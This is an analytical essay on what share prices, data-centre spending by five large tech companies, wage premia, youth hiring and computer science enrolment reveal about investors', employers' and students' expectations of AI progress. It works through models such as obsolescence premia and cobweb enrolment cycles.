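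| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price of AI shares, as a multiple of yearly dividends | Price of other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1%, if a fifth of singularities cause extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Investors in this model pay twice as much for AI shares without expecting very fast growth. With a 1% yearly chance, they expect AI dividends to grow by about 4.2% a year at first, and other dividends by 2.2%. A forecaster who didn't know about the insurance motive might apply the 9.9% expected return on other shares to AI shares. The formula would then imply growth of about 6%, nearly two points too high.

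The prices in the table are Chen's exact solutions. The paper's shorter formula can be inaccurate when used to try other assumptions. In the 1% case, it gives a multiple of 76 for AI shares, almost three times the exact figure. It assumes that AI shares would be as attractive after a singularity as before it, even though AI companies would have less of the economy left to gain.

If the household expects the state to tax AI owners and share out the money, it has less need for AI shares as insurance and will pay less for them, even if its AI timeline is the same. The risk of extinction also lowers the price, because the shares can't insure people against dying.

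There is little evidence for a large insurance premium. Chen points out that the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but accepts that faster earnings growth explains part of this and that many Nasdaq companies have little to do with AI. In early December Nvidia's price was less than 13 times its annual profit at the latest rate, which leaves little room for a premium unless investors expect those profits to fall. A share that can drop 14% in a day because of an accounting inquiry is also poor insurance against losing a job. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen says that one result, about when households would block AI development, is wrong as stated, though this does not affect the evidence from share prices.

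New listings can help test Chen's model, in which the premium exists because ordinary investors can't buy the private capital that would gain most. If investors held Nvidia partly as a substitute for AI developers they couldn't buy, some should switch now that Anthropic's shares trade on the stock market. 卢 reports that Anthropic's shares reached a record close on 2 December, when Nvidia's fell 3%. But one day of opposite movements doesn't prove that investors switched, and Nvidia had many other problems.

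### Winners, losers and the Citrini essay

Comparing companies with one another avoids some of these problems, because a change in interest rates or in investors' general nervousness moves most shares together. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) estimated how much of each American company's work generative AI could do, based on the tasks in its employees' occupations. After the release of ChatGPT, shares in the most exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares in the least exposed. Results varied widely, even between companies in the same industry.

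A company with many employees exposed to AI gains if it saves on wages and keeps the savings, but loses if competitors pass their savings on to customers or if customers use AI instead of buying its product. A translation agency and a bank might have equally exposed staff, but only the agency's customers could easily do without it. A forecaster who wants to know how much disruption investors expect should therefore look at how much share price changes differ between companies, as well as at which group of companies gains.

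If Citrini's essay caused the fall in shares in February 2026, investors were worried that AI would work so well that it would harm the economy. Investors who sold in October were worried that AI would earn too little. Since either worry can lower a share index, its direction alone doesn't show how soon investors expect AI to advance.

The pattern of losses across companies is more informative. In a Citrini-style scare, shares in companies that lend or sell to office workers should fall further than shares in chip makers, because the chip makers would still have customers. In October, however, the sell-off reached the chip makers.

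### Companies whose profits lie ahead

The reverse calculation starts from a company's profit, but AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic may spend most of what they earn on computing power for years. Their investors have to estimate the profit needed at a later date instead. If a company is worth *V* today and investors require an annual return *r*, it must be worth *V*(1 + *r*)^*n* after *n* years. Dividing that value by the price-to-earnings ratio expected then gives the profit it must be making.

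Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and that in five years its shares will trade at 25 times yearly profit, as those of a mature and successful company might. If investors require a 15% yearly return, the company must be worth $2.01 trillion by then, which requires a yearly profit of $80 billion. At the ends of Vanguard's range, 10% and 25%, the required profit is $64 billion and $122 billion. The developer will probably also issue new shares to pay for computing power. If the new shares make up a fifth of the company, today's shareholders will own four-fifths of the profit, and the required profit rises from $80 billion to $100 billion.

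These figures are averages over success and failure. If investors see a one in three chance that the developer will still be among the leaders in five years, and expect it to be worth nothing otherwise, it must make $240 billion if it succeeds, not far short of what Nvidia makes now. A $1 trillion valuation could therefore reflect near-certainty of a large, ordinary software business or a modest chance of one of the most profitable companies in history. Only the second view requires investors to believe that AI might have dramatic effects, and they can hold it while thinking those effects fairly unlikely.

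### What five companies' spending implies

Companies have to pay for the data centres they order whether or not customers turn up. Wachter and Wachter (a finance professor at the Wharton School and an employee of the investment firm Point72) treat this spending as evidence of what executives expect from AI. They ask how productive AI must become for the spending to be worthwhile. Their data cover Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

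| Company | 2022, $bn | 2025, $bn | 2026 forecast, $bn | Total for 2024 to 2027, $bn | Implied productivity multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | 700 | 2.0 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | 441 | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 180 | 579 | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | 534 | 3.6 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | 198 | 6.1 |
| All five | 155 | 381 | 755 | 2,452 | 2.7 |

The last column uses a standard model of investment, in which a company keeps adding equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover wear and tear and the return that investors require. In the model, if AI becomes *m* times as productive, the best amount of equipment also becomes *m* times as large. A forecaster can therefore calculate *m* from how much equipment the companies had before and how much they are adding.

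Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced it. The companies must then have owned equipment worth 155/0.25, or $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they replace a year's wear on the old stock, expand it *m*-fold, and then replace three years' wear on the larger stock:

2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25*m*]

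The solution is *m* = 2.69, which means that in the model the AI sector's yearly output has to rise from about $870 billion before the boom to $2.3 trillion after it.

An advantage of this calculation over the one for Nvidia is that *m* is the same whether investors want a return of 10% or 25%. The required return affects the best amount of equipment equally before and after the boom, so it cancels out. The calculation would go wrong only if the required return changed. If investors became more willing to fund AI after 2023, part of the extra building would reflect cheaper funding rather than higher expected productivity.

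Other assumptions matter more. Spending in 2027 makes up $1,090 billion, or 44%, of the total, but no company had issued formal guidance for that year. Wachter and Wachter estimated it from leases, customer contracts and similar commitments. If the five companies spent only as much in 2027 as in 2026, *m* would be 2.4, and if they returned to the 2025 level it would be 2.0. The 2022 baseline, however, lowers *m* because it includes Amazon's warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI. If half of that year's spending had nothing to do with AI and continued unchanged, *m* would be 4.4. Under most reasonable changes to the assumptions, *m* is still at least 2, but the estimate is not precise enough to justify a second decimal place.

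### Five points of growth or 58

After estimating one jump in productivity, Wachter and Wachter consider what would happen if 2029 and 2030 each had a 50% chance of another jump of the same size.

| Further jumps | Their name for it | Probability | AI's share of output | Extra GDP by 2030 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moderate | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| One | Transformative | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% | 2.8% |
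| Two | Singularity | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% | 8.3% |

The paper's introduction gives the top figure as about 40 percentage points, but its abstract, detailed results and conclusion all give about 58. The shares of output show that 58 is right. AI made up 3.1% of output before the boom, and the model holds the rest of the economy constant to isolate AI's contribution. The rest's share falls from 96.9% to 61.3%, so total output must have grown by 0.969/0.613 − 1, which is 58%. Growth of 40% would have left AI with a share of about 31%, not 38.7%. Perhaps the introduction gives AI's final share of output by mistake.

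Only the first row comes from spending. Wachter and Wachter chose a 50% chance for each later jump because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, citing the wide spread of published AI forecasts. Their probabilities imply average extra growth of about 26% by 2030, but four-fifths of that comes from the assumed 50% chances. The companies' budgets support an extra 5% of GDP over seven years. This is much larger than the productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects from AI, which Wachter and Wachter cite, but small compared with transformative AI as economists usually define it. Even the "singularity" row averages 8.3% a year, well below the 20 or 30% that a tenfold rise in growth would mean.

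For the years after 2030, they use share prices. In May 2026 the S&P 500 paid dividends of 1.06% of its value. They add an assumed 5% risk premium to the 2.7% yield on thirty-year TIPS, round the required return up to 8%, and get long-run growth of about 7% a year. In the model, this matches a 4% chance each year of another 2.7-fold jump. Like the Nvidia calculation, this result depends on the assumed risk premium. At a premium of 3.5%, the yearly chance falls to about 3%. Dividends also leave out the money companies spend buying back their own shares. Nvidia's latest quarterly dividend costs it about $6 billion, a fifth of the $28.1 billion it returned to shareholders in the quarter. If, for illustration, the whole index returned 3% of its value each year, total profits would have to grow by nearer 5% a year, and the chance of a jump would be below 3%.

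### Big spending and ordinary bond yields

Wachter and Wachter's model suggests that executives and bond investors may not disagree much about an AI boom, even if only the executives appear to expect one. The model separates people's dislike of risk from their dislike of uneven consumption over time, which the savings formula combines in *γ*. With risk aversion at 3, the safe interest rate after inflation is 3.63% without AI. It rises to only 3.81% in the moderate scenario, 4.00% in the transformative one and 4.18% in the singularity.

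Rates move so little because investors can't count on the boom. In the extreme version, where AI already makes up the whole economy, people expect 3.7 extra points of growth a year. The savings formula would add 3.7 points to the interest rate if that growth were certain and *γ* were 1. But the expected growth comes from a 4% chance each year of a huge jump, and cautious people don't spend more today because of a jump that probably won't happen this year. The safe rate rises by 2 points if risk aversion is 1, by half a point if it is 3 and by less than 0.1 if it is 6.

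With risk aversion at 3, the premium on shares rises from 0.39% to 1.00% in the singularity scenario. It reaches 3.5% only when AI is the whole economy, and the abstract's claim of a rise of about 3 points comes from that case. Wachter and Wachter also estimate that faster growth could make US government debt safer and so cut Treasury yields by 20 to 40 basis points, offsetting much of the half-point rise in interest rates. Bond investors could therefore share the executives' expectations while yields stay within their usual range. That would not hold if the executives were highly confident of 30% annual growth soon, but their budgets don't imply that.

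### Do the companies know, or are they afraid?

Wachter and Wachter's method assumes that the companies are, on the whole, not destroying value. They infer what managers must believe for the spending to make sense, and accept that managers could be wrong, as those who laid too much optical fibre in the late 1990s were. The method would face a more serious problem if managers were spending heavily without holding the belief at all.

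Suppose a company's existing business is worth $1.5 trillion, and its executives see a 20% chance that a rival's AI will destroy half of that value unless they build their own. The expected loss is $150 billion, so spending up to that amount on protection makes sense even if AI never brings the company new customers. Five companies in this position would spend up to $750 billion between them, about the capital spending forecast for 2026. Their budgets would then reflect a 20% chance of serious disruption, not a confident forecast that productivity will rise 2.7-fold.

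A race that only one company can win has the same effect. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 paper by Dasgupta and Stiglitz, who showed that each firm in such a race invests as if it might capture most of the market, so together they invest too much. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, which gives the multiples from 2.0 to 6.1 in the table. This shows that no single company is responsible for the result. It does not rule out fear as an explanation, because a company that overspends to protect itself will also have a high multiple.

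Signed contracts are better evidence that the companies have reasons beyond fear. Microsoft's commitments on leases that had not yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Oracle's customers have paid in advance for chips, or bought the chips themselves and supplied them to Oracle, which gives it some information about demand. But Wachter and Wachter's estimate for Amazon in 2027 rests partly on Amazon's commitments to OpenAI and Anthropic. The five budgets are therefore not independent forecasts, because some of the spending depends on what two AI developers believe and on their ability to pay.

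Spending also looks modest compared with what AI executives predict. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion. That is 22 times the AI sector's output in their model for 2027, and it would take about three further jumps, one more than their most extreme scenario allows. If the five companies fully believed such forecasts, they would have reason to build much more, unless shortages of chips and power are holding them back. Wachter and Wachter also list reasons companies might spend too little, such as managers' dislike of risk or a dominant company's incentive to limit supply to protect its prices.

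Companies that were indifferent to AI would not spend this much. Sarma and colleagues compare the spending with the AI boom of the 1980s, whose most ambitious project, a knowledge base called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade. The five companies now spend that much about every six hours. Even an executive who invests out of fear must believe that AI could become good enough to threaten a large and profitable business. But that belief is about the next few years, since most of the equipment will wear out by the early 2030s. It is also about AI that customers will pay for, which may be much less capable than what researchers mean by AGI.

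The companies' first formal guidance for 2027 should help show whether they are spending to meet known demand or out of fear of falling behind. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all gave their first figures for 2026 in January or February of that year. A company that spends because its customers have signed contracts should keep building when a rival cuts back, and might even speed up to win the rival's customers, while one that fears falling behind could cut back as soon as the others did. If one large budget shrinks early in 2027 and the rest soon follow, with no matching loss of contracts, a forecaster should give much less weight to the 2.7 figure.

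## Reading wages and pay premia

Most differences in pay reflect what employers need now, whereas the budget for a data centre depends on what a company expects AI to earn over several years. Expectations about AI affect wages mainly by influencing whether people enter an occupation.

In this respect a wage is more like the rent on a house than its price. If the government plans a motorway next door, the house may lose value at once, while the rent stays the same until the lorries arrive. Nobody can buy or sell a career, so there is no price to watch. But training for years is an investment, much like buying a house, so a forecaster can calculate the obsolescence premium the way an investor would value an asset.

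### A career as a long-lived asset

Suppose a safe job pays 100 a year for ever. A threatened job pays *w* a year until AI takes it over, which happens with probability *h* each year. Workers who lose it earn 60 a year elsewhere. If people discount future pay at a rate *r*, the safe career is worth 100/*r* today and the fallback is worth 60/*r*.

Let *V* be the value of the threatened career. The yearly return on it, *rV*, has to equal this year's pay plus the expected change in its value:

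*rV* = *w* + *h*(60/*r* − *V*)

People will enter the threatened job only if *V* is at least 100/*r*. Substituting that value gives the lowest pay that attracts them:

*w* = 100 + 40*h*/*r*

At a discount rate of 5%, entrants need 116 if the yearly chance of automation is 2%, and 140 if it is 5%. But careers end, and a worker about to retire has little pay left to lose. The table repeats the calculation, counting only the pay workers would lose before retirement.

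| Years of work left | Pay needed if *h* is 2% | Pay needed if *h* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Endless | 116 | 140 |
| 40 | 112 | 130 |
| 20 | 107 | 118 |
| 10 | 104 | 110 |

Assuming an endless career overstates the premium for a new graduate by about a third, so a forecaster who works backwards from a premium on that assumption will underestimate the risk that workers see. A 10% premium implies a yearly chance of 1.25% with an endless career and about 1.7% with a 40-year one. The table also shows that a premium too small to attract a 25-year-old can be a good deal for a 55-year-old, which is why the average age of workers in a threatened occupation should rise.

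The discount rate and the fallback wage matter as much as career length. In the endless case with *h* at 2%, entrants need a wage of 127 if the discount rate *r* is 3% and 108 if it is 10%. Raising the fallback wage from 60 to 80 halves the premium. Fallback jobs may be poor ones. *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* (Song, Brand and colleagues, 2026) found that American workers in declining occupations with high exposure to AI were 5.2 times more likely to move into another declining occupation than into a growing one, and that nearly 70% moved down or sideways.

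The biggest limitation is that the premium depends on differences in risk between occupations. Suppose the "safe" job also has a 4% yearly chance of automation, with the same fallback, while the threatened job has 5%. The premium then shrinks from 40 to about 4. If people expected AI to take over every job at the same time, there would be no premium. So although pay differences can show that workers expect AI to replace translators but not plumbers, they can't show that workers expect it to replace everyone, which is closer to what most forecasts of AGI describe.

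### Horse-team drivers before the motor truck

*Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) looks for this premium among American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons. Motor trucks went on sale in the 1890s, but in 1910 there were only about 10,000 on American roads. By 1920 there were more than a million, partly because the First World War had shown how useful they were. The paper treats the years from about 1910 to 1919 as a period when teamsters could see trucks coming but had lost little work to them.

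The number of teamsters fell from 422,000 in 1910 to 351,000 in 1920, then halved to 178,000 by 1930. The study linked individual men across censuses to track who joined and who left. Compared with men who were 20 in 1900, men who were 20 in 1910 were only about two-thirds as likely to have become teamsters ten years later, and young teamsters were about four-fifths as likely to have stayed. But the oldest men became more likely both to join and to stay. There was no comparable pattern in general labouring, which was the largest source of new teamsters and the most common destination outside farming for those who left.

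The most persuasive evidence in the study is that older men moved into the occupation from other work, as a temporary pay premium would lead them to do. Falling demand could also make an occupation older, because young people stop joining while older workers keep the only job they know, but it would not draw in older men from other work.

The evidence on wages is weaker. Union pay scales in five cities show that teamsters' pay had risen 8.1% relative to similar trades by 1919, compared with 1913 to 1916, but the rise is only marginally significant. It then dropped 19.8% in one year. The war could also have raised teamsters' pay by increasing demand for haulage. Cavounidis and colleagues reply that the tonnage carried by rail was flat from 1916 to 1920, apart from a dip in 1919, but army depots and ports could have needed more wagons even if national rail freight didn't rise. Age was also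 an earlier signal than pay, since the workforce was already ageing between 1900 and 1910 and pay began to rise only in 1917.

The formula gives a rough idea of what teamsters expected. After the drop, they earned about 12% less, relative to similar trades, than before the war. With that loss in place of 40% and *r* at 5%, a premium of 8.1% implies a yearly chance of trucks taking over of about 3% for an endless career and 4.5% for a 40-year one. The average wait would then be 20 to 30 years. In fact, teamsters' pay collapsed within a year of its peak. The expectation may still have been sensible before the war, since *Scientific American* wrote in 1918 that the war had brought trucks forward by perhaps twenty years. But a forecaster who relied on teamsters' pay would have expected the fall to come much later than it did.

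Cavounidis and colleagues ran a similar test on computers. In 2013 Frey and Osborne published estimates of the probability that computers would displace each of 702 occupations by 2030. The test covered 152 occupations that had been growing until 2013 and did not shrink by more than 18% afterwards, to leave out those that computers had already hit hard. From 2013 to 2019, an occupation with a 100% probability added jobs about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than one with a probability of zero. Its pay grew about 0.7 points a year faster, and its workers' average age rose by about an extra month each year. This fits the obsolescence premium better than falling demand, which should have lowered pay. But nobody knows whether workers in those jobs had heard of the estimates or worried about them.

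Today's truck drivers only partly fit the pattern. Relative to similar occupations, entry between 2005–06 and 2015–18 fell sharply among men aged 30 to 45, rose among most older men, and changed little among men under 30. The evidence on pay is mixed. Cavounidis and colleagues remark that self-driving trucks seem to have been "five years away" for a decade. If people have avoided the job because they expected self-driving trucks, they acted on a forecast that was at least premature.

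### A key to wages and entry

Pay and entry are more informative together than separately, because changes in employers' demand move them in the same direction, while changes in workers' reluctance to enter move them in opposite directions.

| Pay | Entry | Usual reading | Main rival explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down, and the workforce ages | Workers expect automation | Machines have already taken the easy tasks, leaving expert work | Older people join from other occupations if the cause is expected automation |
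| Down | Down | Employers are replacing workers now | A recession, or a correction after too much hiring | Occupations that AI can't do shrink as well in a recession |
| Up | Up | AI makes the work more valuable | The industry is booming for other reasons | Pay rises most where workers use AI most |
| Down | Up | AI makes the job easier to learn | More graduates or migrants are looking for work | Employers ask for fewer qualifications |

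The rival explanation in the first row comes from *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), which compares two jobs in which computers took over routine tasks. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, so the remaining work needed more expertise, and pay rose while employment fell. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that had required skill, so more people could do the job, and pay fell while employment grew. The accounting clerks' pay rise reflects automation that has already happened, though it looks like an obsolescence premium.

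The inventory clerks belong in the last row. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, argue that generative AI can have the same effect by lowering the expertise an occupation requires, which widens the pool of people who could do it. If workers also come to expect automation, the wider pool pushes pay down while the expectation pushes it up, so flat pay is not evidence that workers don't expect automation.

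### AI researchers' pay

In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed how common such offers were, and a few offers to famous researchers are weak evidence of pay across the field. But pay for the best-known researchers clearly rose while the field was growing, which puts these researchers in the third row of the key.

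An employer can pay a $100 million bonus without expecting transformative AI. Meta spent $72 billion on capital equipment in 2025. If one researcher's ideas made that equipment 0.14% more useful, the gain would cover the bonus in a year. The bonus therefore adds little evidence beyond Meta's capital budget. It mostly reflects how much computing power a good idea can now be applied to, and how few people have a record of producing them.

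Researchers who expect AI to take over AI research have their own reason to want a lot of money soon. If the yearly chance of that is 30% and the other values are as before, then by the formula entrants need 340, more than three times the pay of a safe job. That premium is far too small to explain a $100 million bonus, and needing so much should put people off entering the field, which has not happened.

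How employers pay researchers could be better evidence of expectations than how much they pay. A company that expected AI to do most research within two years would have little reason to pay people to stay for four. Shares also tie researchers' pay to their employer's success, so a researcher who turns down a large cash offer to keep shares in an AI developer shows more confidence than one who takes the cash. That confidence may be in the company's profits, though, and not in any particular AI timeline.

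### The premium for AI skills

Employers also pay extra for AI skills in ordinary jobs. Alekseeva, Azar and colleagues (2021) studied American job advertisements from the 2010s in *The demand for AI skills in the labor market*. Advertised pay was 11% higher in jobs that asked for AI skills than in other jobs at the same firm, but only 5% higher than in other jobs with the same title. More than half of the 11% therefore came from the kinds of job that ask for AI skills rather than from the skills themselves.

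These premia mainly show that the skills were scarce at the time. They could also contain a little information about expectations, because the premium a worker needs to justify learning a skill depends on how long they expect it to be useful. Suppose learning it costs a tenth of a year's pay. At a 5% discount rate, a worker who expects to use the skill for ten years needs about 1.3% extra pay a year to recover the cost, and one who expects to use it for two years needs 5.4%. A premium that stays high after the skill becomes easy to learn could mean that workers expect the skill to go out of date quickly. Job advertisements are also becoming harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose payroll study is discussed below, cite evidence that generative AI leads employers to post more vacancies that they have less intention of filling.

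The wage premium for work that AI can also do is a separate measure that might reveal fear of automation. Wyonch (2026), writing for Canada's C.D. Howe Institute, cites British research which found that the premium on AI-exposed tasks fell by 12% between 2017 and 2024. Expectations of automation alone should have raised it. The fall is consistent with workers being replaced or the work becoming easier to learn, but most of the period came before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't be the whole cause. The change in pay may also be small, since a 12% fall would reduce a premium of 20%, for example, to 17.6%.

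### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known American evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

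The gap comes from less hiring, not from more people leaving. Base pay has hardly moved, and starting pay for young recruits shows no clear relationship with exposure. This combination of lower entry and flat pay falls between the first two rows of the key. Employers may be replacing workers while pay adjusts slowly, or employers may want fewer workers at the same time as fewer people want the jobs.

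Software developers come closest to the obsolescence pattern. After ChatGPT appeared, pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, while hiring fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have cut their lower-paid posts first, which would raise average pay without anyone getting a rise, or that fewer young people were looking for such jobs. The second could reflect fear of automation. But the gap in pay growth shrank late in the period, when fear should have been growing. Most graduates in those years had also chosen their degrees before ChatGPT, and the recent fall in computer science enrolment will affect the supply of developers mostly from now on.

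Several findings weaken the case that AI caused the gap:

- Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates halves the difference between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9. AI may be best at what colleges teach, in which case this comparison removes part of its effect, or graduates may be struggling for other reasons.
- Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic. Their employment among the young rose 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020 and has since fallen 30, so the first 13 points of the fall only undid the boom.
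- A large national survey shows a much smaller gap. From 2022 to 2024 it was 2.2 points, against 13.2 in the payroll data, which over-represent large firms.

Remote work is another possible explanation for the decline in junior hiring. According to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million hires in four English-speaking countries and found that the effect of AI largely disappeared once they accounted for working from home. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with their payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of junior recruits. The two effects are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home are often the ones a language model can do.

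Statistics Canada's results point the other way. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that between 2022 and 2026 the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3.0% in the jobs most vulnerable to it. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs dropped from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have been correcting for earlier overhiring. The agency's economist, Tahsin Mehdi, also mentions American tariffs and swings in immigration. If youth hiring fell most in the jobs AI affects least, expectations about AI are unlikely to be the main cause.

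*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Yet total employment at firms that use AI heavily does not clearly differ from that at other firms. Fewer contracts are also ending, which leaves firms with fewer posts to fill, whatever they expect from AI.

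### Whether employers are acting on expectations

Junior hiring can fall because employers expect AI to do the work later, even if it has not yet replaced anyone. Suppose a trainee costs a firm 30 more than they produce in the first year, breaks even in the second, and produces 15 more than they cost in each of the next three. Over five years the firm gains 15. If its managers expect AI to do the job from the fourth year, the firm would recover only 15 of the 30 it spent, so it stops hiring trainees. Hiring can therefore fall without any change in pay or any layoffs, which is the pattern in the American payroll data.

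The same data also contain evidence that AI is already replacing workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group, by about 10% for each standard deviation more automation. More work alongside AI was not associated with a significant fall. If employers were only anticipating AI, they would have less reason to concentrate hiring cuts where people already delegate tasks to it. But present use is a reasonable guide to future use, so the pattern doesn't rule out anticipation.

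Contract type could help to separate the two. A French permanent contract is hard to end, so an employer who expects to need someone for only two or three years has a reason to offer a temporary one. If temporary hiring in exposed occupations rose while permanent hiring fell, employers would still need the work but doubt that the need will last. If both fell, employers would already need less of the work. The French data are therefore the most promising of the three for reading expectations, though they would show only what employers expect of office work over the next few years.

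## Reading enrolment and career choice

Choosing a degree is a longer commitment than hiring a trainee, so enrolment should reflect longer-term expectations than hiring does. But published enrolment figures combine choices that students made in several years, and many of the factors that influence those choices have little to do with AI.

### What an enrolment figure counts

Enrolment in a subject usually means the number of students across all years of the course. Suppose 100 students start each year and stay for four years, so 400 are enrolled. If only 52 start next year, the total drops to 352, a fall of 12%, although the number choosing the subject has almost halved. If later intakes also stay at 52, the total will keep falling for three more years, to 208, even though the number choosing the subject is no longer falling.

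When a course has more applicants than places, interest can fall some way before enrolment does. Mark Hopkins, who chairs computer science at Williams College, said in MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) that the department had spent a decade turning students away from its introductory courses.

Students also choose with little information. In *Opening the Black Box of College Major Choice* (2022), Ersoy and Speer gave students facts about different subjects and recorded how their plans changed. The students began with mistaken ideas. Learning that a subject's graduates were more likely to find work drew them towards it, but learning what those graduates earned had no effect. Fashion influences colleges too. Neumont University in Salt Lake City renamed itself the Neumont College of Computer Science in 2017 and changed back in 2025.

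### The cobweb model

In the 1970s the labour economist Richard Freeman explained the booms and busts in engineering with a cobweb model, in which many students enrol when pay is high, then graduate together and push pay down. In the example below, 100,000 people graduate in a subject each year and start on $80,000. Demand then jumps, and employers will pay $100,000 each for the same number of graduates. Each extra 10,000 graduates lowers starting pay by $4,000, and each extra $1,000 of starting pay attracts 2,000 more students.

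| Year | Graduates | Starting pay | Students who enrol that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $100,000 | 140,000 |
| 4 | 140,000 | $84,000 | 108,000 |
| 8 | 108,000 | $96,800 | 133,600 |
| 12 | 133,600 | $86,560 | 113,120 |

The swings shrink until about 122,000 people graduate each year, with a starting salary of $91,000. Between year 0 and year 4 the intake falls by 23%, although employers' demand hasn't changed since the initial jump. A forecaster who saw only the intake might conclude that some new fear was putting students off.

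Freeman fitted a model of this kind to American engineers from 1948 to 1967. It explained roughly 90% of the variation in first-year enrolment, though much of the fit came from the total number of first-year students in all subjects. Large graduating classes tended to come before small intakes. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018), temporary visas have since made the cycles shorter and milder, because employers can bring in engineers from abroad within a year.

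Ryoo and Rosen tested whether students are as short-sighted as the model assumes. According to the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, they compared a model in which students look only at current pay with others in which they use past pay, forecasts of future pay or both. The models with forward-looking students fitted the data on engineers better. Such students are less likely to enrol when many people are already on the course. In the example, students who could see 140,000 classmates would expect to start on $84,000, and some would choose another subject, so enrolment would swing less.

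In *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004), Ryoo and Rosen claim only that a model with some forward-looking elements fits reasonably well. It may fit less well for doctorates, which take longer and whose students seem to respond more to current conditions. Even students who look ahead may be considering something other than AI. For example, a sensible student who saw the number of computer science graduates triple in a decade might have avoided the subject even without language models.

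### Why computer science enrolment is falling

The best current data on American colleges come from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, a nonprofit that collects their enrolment records. Its *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), published on 29 October, shows that enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% in a year at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. Over two years, the field has lost 18% of its undergraduates and 27% of its graduate students. Undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6% in all subjects combined and by 6.2% in four-year health courses.

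Enrolment fell 18% over two years and 12.4% in the latest one. If nobody switched subject after starting, then for every 100 students who used to start each year, 74 started in 2025 and 54 in 2026. Enrolment would then fall another 14% in autumn 2027 even if the intake stayed at its 2026 level. Some students do switch, so the drop in the intake is probably smaller. At Cornell, the number of students declaring the major fell by roughly 15% in a year, MarketWatch reports, while Carleton, a small college in Minnesota, has 73 final-year computer science students and 34 in the year below.

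Visa problems are a poor explanation for the undergraduate decline. In spring 2026, computer science enrolment at four-year colleges fell by 8.4% while the number of international undergraduates in all subjects rose by 3.9%, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Visa problems matter much more for graduate courses. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the number of international graduate students had grown by about 50% over several years before federal policies disrupted the visa process. New limits on federal loans for graduate students also took effect this year, according to The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026). The 27% fall in graduate enrolment is therefore weak evidence about AI.

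The earlier boom explains more of the undergraduate fall. Enrolment in four-year computer science degrees rose from 148,886 students in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then fell to 206,442 in 2025, according to MarketWatch. If it falls by 12.4% this year, to about 181,000, it will still be 21% above its 2018 level. The number of computer science majors peaked at Dartmouth in 2021 and at Grinnell in 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have been the reason. Enrolment also boomed and collapsed around the dot-com bubble, when fear that AI would write code was not a factor.

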